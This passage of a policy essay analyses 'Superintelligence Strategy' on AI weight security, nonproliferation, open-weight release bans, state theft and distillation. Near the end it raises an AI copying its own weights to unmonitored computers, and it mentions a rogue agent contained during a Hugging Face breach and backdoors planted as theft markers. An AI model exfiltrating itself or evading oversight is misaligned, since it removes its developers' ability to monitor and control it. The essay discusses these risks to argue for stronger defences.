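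The leading labs may not have reached even that. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic had called sophisticated insiders "out of scope" for its current safeguards, along with state hackers who use previously unknown flaws. An ideological employee with deep technical access could be such an insider, so this exclusion leaves a gap in the protection that the paper calls for, as well as in protection against China.

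The security target in *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions only terrorists and insiders, which is a problem because the paper itself cites North Korea as a rogue state that has stolen billions by hacking. The FBI has blamed North Korean hackers for stealing more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Suspected North Korean hacks have cost cryptocurrency companies over $13 billion since 2021, and the average loss per attack has risen from $50 million to $185 million.

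Weights are harder to steal than digital coins because a leading model takes up terabytes, which RAND notes makes unauthorized copying easier to detect or prevent. But some of the methods used against Binance could work against an AI lab. Binance first traced the theft to an engineer's compromised laptop and later found other points of entry. Its investigation also described months of preparation and sham job interviews, according to a Futurism report in November. To stop such an attacker, a lab would probably need security level 4, the lowest that RAND designed for state-backed hackers.

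Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that chip controls provide a second barrier, since North Korea would still need hardware to run a stolen model. Chip controls would limit how widely it could use the model, but a hacking team might need only a few chips. They could also argue that North Korea, unlike a terrorist cell, has territory and a government that other states can punish. But the risk of punishment has not stopped the thefts so far.

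Models are also becoming more valuable to steal. Unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems that protect information online, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). A government that funds its weapons programs with stolen cryptocurrency would want that ability.

AI is making small groups of attackers more capable. Anthropic said in September that AI now lets lone operators run hacking campaigns of a kind once limited to states (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*). That month, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. Getting into a company is much easier than copying its best-protected file, but RAND's levels are based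 on the assumption that attackers with few people and little money have limited abilities. If AI lets a terrorist group hack like a state, a lab will need stronger defenses to meet the same target. Defenders can use AI to find their own flaws first, but they have to do so continually.

### How long can nonproliferation work?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, objected directly to this part of the strategy in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees that AI could help terrorists cause mass casualties, and that some will try. But she thinks trying to deny them access indefinitely would be ineffective and harmful to freedom.

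Her argument depends on the difference between training the best model and matching a fixed level of ability. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so only a few organizations can do it. But once someone has reached a given ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Suppose a model able to help a novice make a pathogen first costs $100 million to train. If the cost fell fivefold each year, it would be $800,000 after three years. Toner says a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done only a couple of years later on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip.

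She asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear controls were enormously costly even though uranium is a physical bottleneck. Advanced chips are a bottleneck too, but mainly for training the newest models.

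Toner would instead use the time before an ability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for it. Governments could help utilities improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and build systems to detect outbreaks. Many of these measures would help whichever model an attacker used. DNA screening, for instance, can stop a dangerous order even if the buyer's AI has no safeguards.

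Hendrycks and colleagues are closer to this position than Toner suggests. She reads them as wanting to block access indefinitely, but they write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and that it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner supports limited efforts to delay the spread of dangerous abilities, including keeping the newest models private. Both want delay and preparation, but Toner puts most of the effort into preparation, while the paper describes the controls in detail and says little about how to use the time they provide.

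The paper's forecast suggests that time would be short. If automated research made dangerous abilities spread ten times faster, a two-year buffer would last about ten weeks. Software companies might fix many flaws in that time, but utilities could not replace their old equipment, and vaccine factories take much longer to build. Toner acknowledges that her approach may fail if AI advances very quickly. The best argument for the controls she criticizes is that even a short delay would be valuable in that case.

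### The proposed ban and the open models of 2026

Hendrycks and colleagues say that publishing model weights has clear benefits and can help safety research, and they want developers to weigh the risks and benefits before each release. They set a firm limit, an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists. They also want to restrict open-weight models with advanced hacking abilities.

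"Superintelligence Strategy" bases its ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models partly on the Biological Weapons Convention. This is an odd choice, because elsewhere it classes the convention as a low-control approach and recommends something closer to the international agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical programs. Inspection would matter a great deal, because a violation would be obvious once a company had published the weights, but by then it would be too late to enforce the ban. Somebody would have to test models beforehand and have the power to block their release.

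No such system held back the open-weight releases of late 2026. The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, according to The Next Web in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests, according to The Rundown AI in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Researchers believe that China's support for open weights is helping it catch up with the United States, according to CBS News in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

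Coding scores don't measure whether a model could help make a virus. But if some systems were already beating experts on virology tests in early 2025, open-weight models have probably reached that standard since, unless their developers removed the virology knowledge. A ban based on such tests might be too late for models already online. A ban based on whether a model helps people do real laboratory work could still be useful, though it would be slower and harder to apply.

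In Washington, the debate has been more about whose open models people use. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were creating a security risk by adopting Chinese open-weight models. They recommended keeping these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They also recommended building up American open models, which might reduce dependence on China, but terrorists can download American models as easily as Chinese ones.

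Open models have also helped defenders. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, helped contain a rogue OpenAI agent during a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026). At the time, American officials were considering a ban on open-weight AI. One incident is not enough to show whether open models help attackers or defenders more, but it is a reason to treat hacking differently from virology. Defenders can run an open model and repair their systems the same day, whereas knowing how to make a pathogen does not provide a vaccine. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system that could reflect such differences, with wider release for models that prove safe and restrictions where there is a credible threat of misuse.

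Any international limit would need China's agreement. Its intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, has named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese experts studied whether their governments could work together against misuse by such actors. The two countries therefore have some shared concern to build on. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and a ban would deprive China of a successful way to win foreign users, while leading American labs, which keep their weights private, would give up much less. The United States would probably have to offer something in return, and China would most likely ask for the advanced chips that Washington is trying to withhold.

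## Theft of weights by a rival superpower

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude a rival superpower's hackers from their security target. They think "superpower-proof" information security is implausible and that a serious attempt at it could do harm. Many people who work on AI security disagree, and see Chinese theft of American weights as one of the main things to prevent.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes the theft of weights by a rival superpower as concerning, but says that publishing weights able to help someone build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse. This ranking makes sense for weapons, because a superpower already has weapons laboratories and other states can threaten it if it misuses what it stole. They can't threaten everyone who downloads published weights.

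"Superintelligence Strategy" favors an outcome in which several responsible states have capable AI and compete over chips and drones. If rivals had similar models, a country's strength would depend more on how many copies it could run and how well it could equip its forces. The United States could then lose a model to China and still keep its advantage, provided it had followed the paper's advice to build chips and drones at home.

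### Is superpower-proof security implausible?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this kind of protection would take years of extreme focus. RAND's 2024 study of weight security gives them some support, since its highest security level, SL5, calls for completely isolated networks, strict limits on how much data can leave them, and special hardware that lets people use a model without reaching its weights. Later evidence also favors the paper's forecast. Twenty-one months after its publication in March 2025, the security reviews that Faisal describes found OpenAI and Anthropic still highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Unlike the paper, RAND concluded from the long timetable that labs should start early if they want the option of stopping such attackers later.

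Labs that spend time and money on security have less of both for research. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most labs "remarkably lax" and say that fixing all the weaknesses soon would make a lab much less competitive. This explains well why a single company will not do it voluntarily. It is a weaker objection to a government requirement, which would slow all American labs together, although Chinese labs would still gain ground.

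The paper's next reason is that security strict enough to stop China would drive out foreign researchers. It states that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit share of the workforce at most American AI companies, but cites no source. If the share is roughly right, the companies would lose many researchers, some of whom would take their knowledge to China. This would also undo the paper's proposal to make immigration easier for AI scientists.

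A lab could avoid part of this drawback by restricting access by job rather than nationality, and by having most researchers use the copy-resistant interfaces that RAND recommends. These measures protect research ideas less well, because the people who develop a better training method have to know how it works. A lab with an international staff could therefore protect its weights fairly well, but a rival could still learn how to produce similar ones.

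Hendrycks and colleagues also expect superpower-proof security to require isolated sites. Staff would have to live and work somewhere remote, which would make hiring even harder, and the site would look like the secret desert project that the paper warns against. A company could instead isolate only a network, by cutting part of an existing data center off from the internet, keeping its unreleased models there, and serving customers from the rest. This would be slow and inconvenient, but staff would not have to move.

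The paper's last reason is that such security would raise the risk of sabotage. This is the only reason that would still apply if strong security were cheap, and it depends on theft's role in deterrence.

### Theft as a way to stay level

The paper's escalation ladder lists stolen weights beside covert sabotage. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay who traced the danger to the gap in capability called stealing a rival's weights "arguably a type of maiming attack", because it narrows that gap. Theft does this by helping the follower catch up rather than by holding the leader back, as sabotage does. The same commenter thought states should preserve their mutual vulnerability, and listed projects that are hard to spy on or steal from as one development that could erode it.

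Hendrycks and Khoja go further, suggesting that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. On this view, theft gives a frightened government an alternative to attacking. Spies who break in to copy a model can also watch its development or quietly sabotage its training. A lab that shuts them out completely removes the mildest options on the escalation ladder, while harsher ones such as missile strikes remain.

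Easy theft might also make governments less eager to race. A forum post, *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, argues that a winner whose weights are easy to steal will not stay ahead for long, which reduces both the benefit of winning and the harm of losing. The post presents this as one plausible effect and does not conclude that better security is harmful overall.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score a state's outcomes in an AI race as 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival races. If a rival that is not racing steals the winner's model with probability *q*, and a successful theft leaves both sides with 2, a lone racer scores 4 − 2*q* on average. When theft is more likely than not, this is less than 3, so holding back is the better choice as long as the other side holds back too. If the other side races, holding back scores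 2*q*, which is no better than the 2 from racing, so easy theft makes mutual restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

This argument is also a problem for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance, partly because they think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. If they are right, China has less to fear from an American lead and less reason to risk a war over it. Hendrycks and his co-authors can't rely on theft to calm rivals while also assuming that the leader will leave them far behind. Their position requires theft to be likely enough to give rivals hope, but not so likely that they no longer need sabotage.

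The victim may not see theft as calming either. Arnold, in AI Frontiers, sees "a fine line" between spying to monitor a rival's progress and stealing secrets to get ahead. An American company that finds Chinese hackers in its network cannot easily tell whether they came to check for a recursion, copy the model or sabotage it. Arnold also thinks the United States would be tolerating more theft than it could commit. China's government has fewer restrictions on surveillance at home, and its AI companies must assist it on request, so American spies would probably find Chinese labs harder to enter. However, Chinese companies publish many of their models anyway.

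### What a stolen copy is worth

How much a theft helps a rival catch up depends on how fast the leader is progressing. As a hypothetical example, a rival six months behind might steal the leader's weights and catch up. The leader then begins an intelligence recursion at ten times the normal pace, the speedup that the paper imagines. One month later, the stolen copy is ten months of ordinary progress behind the leader's newest model, a bigger gap than the six months the theft closed.

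The theft still helps the rival. If its own research continued at the ordinary pace, a month later it would be nine months of ordinary progress behind, instead of 15 without the theft. It would do better if it used the stolen model to speed up its research. At four times the ordinary pace, for example, it would be six months behind after the first month and would fall another six months behind each month after that. To stay close, it would have to steal repeatedly. A new theft every week would keep its copy no more than about ten weeks of ordinary progress behind the leader's model, but this would require permanent access to the leader's systems, which it could lose if a single theft were detected.

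So theft does most to close the gap between rivals when AI progress is slow, which is also when they have least reason to panic. During a recursion, a single theft gains the thief a little time. Theft would be most valuable just before a recursion starts, when the stolen model can already automate research. Banerjee's short informal essay *Why Steal Model Weights?* gives the example of an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor.

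A rival that stole the weights would need chips to keep up with the leader. Each copy of the model takes up hardware, so a country with a tenth of the leader's chips cannot run as many AI researchers or experiments. Banerjee notes that a state like Russia lacks the infrastructure even to sell access to a stolen model at a competitive price. This weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's example. Russia could use a stolen model for hacking or weapons design, but it probably could not keep up with a recursion, so the hope of theft should not reassure it much. China has far more computing power and would gain more, despite American limits on the chips it can buy.

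According to Banerjee, stolen weights reveal a model's architecture but little about how the company trained it, unless the training data included internal documents that the thief can extract by questioning the model. But he adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the company's training secrets too.

The paper suggests that companies declare hidden backdoors, which are behaviors that a secret input sets off. This would further reduce the value of a stolen copy, because a military could not be sure that the model would work properly in a crisis. Banerjee describes a different use, in which a company proves a theft by typing the secret phrase into a suspected copy, though this works only if the thief lets outsiders use it. Backdoors would do less to stop a thief from using the model for research, since its scientists could check the results. They are also in tension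 with the idea that theft would put rivals on an equal footing, because a rival that distrusts its stolen copy has not really caught up.

A superpower that stole the weights might also guard its copy badly. Even if China's leaders had no wish to arm terrorists, a copy in China would give criminals and insiders another place to steal from, and the original developer would have no say over its security. The paper's ranking of theft by a superpower as the lesser evil therefore holds only if the rival protects the weights at least as well as the paper asks American companies to.

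### Theft and distillation since 2025

Public evidence of a government stealing a leading model's weights is thin. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, alleges direct theft of AI technology as well as other kinds of copying. The clearest court case concerned hardware. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer with ties to Chinese technology companies, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and supercomputers. A state that stole weights would have good reason to hide it, and Banerjee thinks the diplomatic consequences would probably stop it from publishing them. The lack of a confirmed case therefore does not show that the labs have prevented every theft.

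Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is much better documented than the theft of weights. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using the method in January 2025, and Anthropic described "industrial-scale" campaigns against Claude in February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to ‘Steal American AI’*. CNAS (2026) reported that a White House memorandum in April used the same phrase for efforts by foreign entities, mainly in China. In September, a warning from American agencies attributed such campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to six China-based companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

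Press accounts sometimes blur the difference between distillation and a break-in. A company can distill a model by asking it many questions through ordinary or fraudulent accounts, without access to its weights. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described the April memorandum as concerning foreigners who break into American networks, but the passage that CNAS quotes is about distillation.

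Distillation itself is common. Toner (2026) told the Senate that Google researchers developed an early form in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and that developers now often use it to create training data. It is hard to police because the objection is only to using it secretly to build a competing product. Companies can block suspicious accounts, but Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that a developer can buy other people's conversations with a model from third parties. China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its AI companies.

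Distillation gives a rival some of the benefits of stealing a model's weights. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that it could let Chinese developers get around chip controls and benefit from billions of dollars of American investment. Distillation saves them part of the cost of training, but they still need chips to run the resulting model. It is uncertain how close the copies come to the originals. The White House said they do not match the originals' full abilities, and Just Security notes that outsiders struggle to measure what any one campaign gained. Distillation may help explain why China is only slightly behind the United States, but so may China's own research.

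A developer can distill only a model it can query. During a recursion, a rival would most want a lab's best research model, but if the lab kept that model for internal use, the rival could not distill it without gaining internal access. Distillation may help China follow the best public models, but it cannot reassure Beijing about a project it has no access to. It is therefore least able to replace theft in the situation that most worries Hendrycks and his colleagues.

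Distillation also weakens the paper's distinction between theft by a superpower and public release. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of running a large covert distillation operation. Lawfare reported that Moonshot was then preparing to publish the weights of its new model, Kimi K3. However much the operation contributed to K3, abilities distilled from a closed American model could reach terrorists if the new model's weights are published. Publishing a distilled model is also much less embarrassing for a rival than publishing stolen weights, because nobody can identify it as an exact copy.

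### The case for stopping state hackers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for securing AI labs against China in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays. He warned that if China stole an AI able to do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion immediately. The United States would lose the lead that might let it slow down and deal with safety problems. He wanted labs to start building the necessary protection at once because it would take years.

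Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share Aschenbrenner's fear of an uncontrolled race, but they disagree with him about what a lead does. He thinks it gives the leader time to be careful, while they think it gives everyone else a reason to attack. His argument needs a leader that would use its lead to slow down, and few governments would trust a rival to do so. But theft does not create caution either. If two countries both have a model capable of starting a recursion, they may each feel pressed to start first, and then two projects could lose control.

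Strong weight security would be useful even without a threat from China. Banerjee includes the model itself among the possible thieves, since an AI acting against its developer's wishes might copy its own weights to computers that nobody monitors. Limits on outgoing data would hinder the AI as well as a hacker. "Superintelligence Strategy" counts an AI agent that nobody can stop among the main dangers, so its own argument supports these protections.

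Some protections against a superpower may be relatively simple, such as limiting how much data can leave a secure part of a data center. If only one gigabyte of unchecked data could leave each day, stealing a two-terabyte set of weights would take 2,000 days, although compression could shorten this. This limit would be much harder to apply to a public chatbot. A company that sent a thousand words a day to each of a billion users would send about six terabytes a day. Unless the company checked that the traffic was really text, a thief could hide the weights in it many times over within a week. An unreleased model used by a few thousand employees is easier to protect and needs protection most.

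AI could also reduce the cost of secure software by writing machine-checkable proofs that a program has certain security properties. Experts can write such proofs, but verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years. If AI could verify the programs that guard a lab's weights much faster, one of the paper's reasons for expecting years of work would weaken. However, the proofs would cover only the properties that someone had specified. A superpower could still try to steal the weights through an employee who misuses legitimate access or a supplier who tampers with a chip.

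Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that experts responding to the December security reviews called for more investment and greater government oversight. A government that followed this advice could reduce the risk of alarming China by protecting the weights while letting inspectors see how a lab was using its chips. China could then check for a recursion without being able to copy the model. If it found one, it would still have to watch the leader pull away, and it would have fewer quiet ways to respond.
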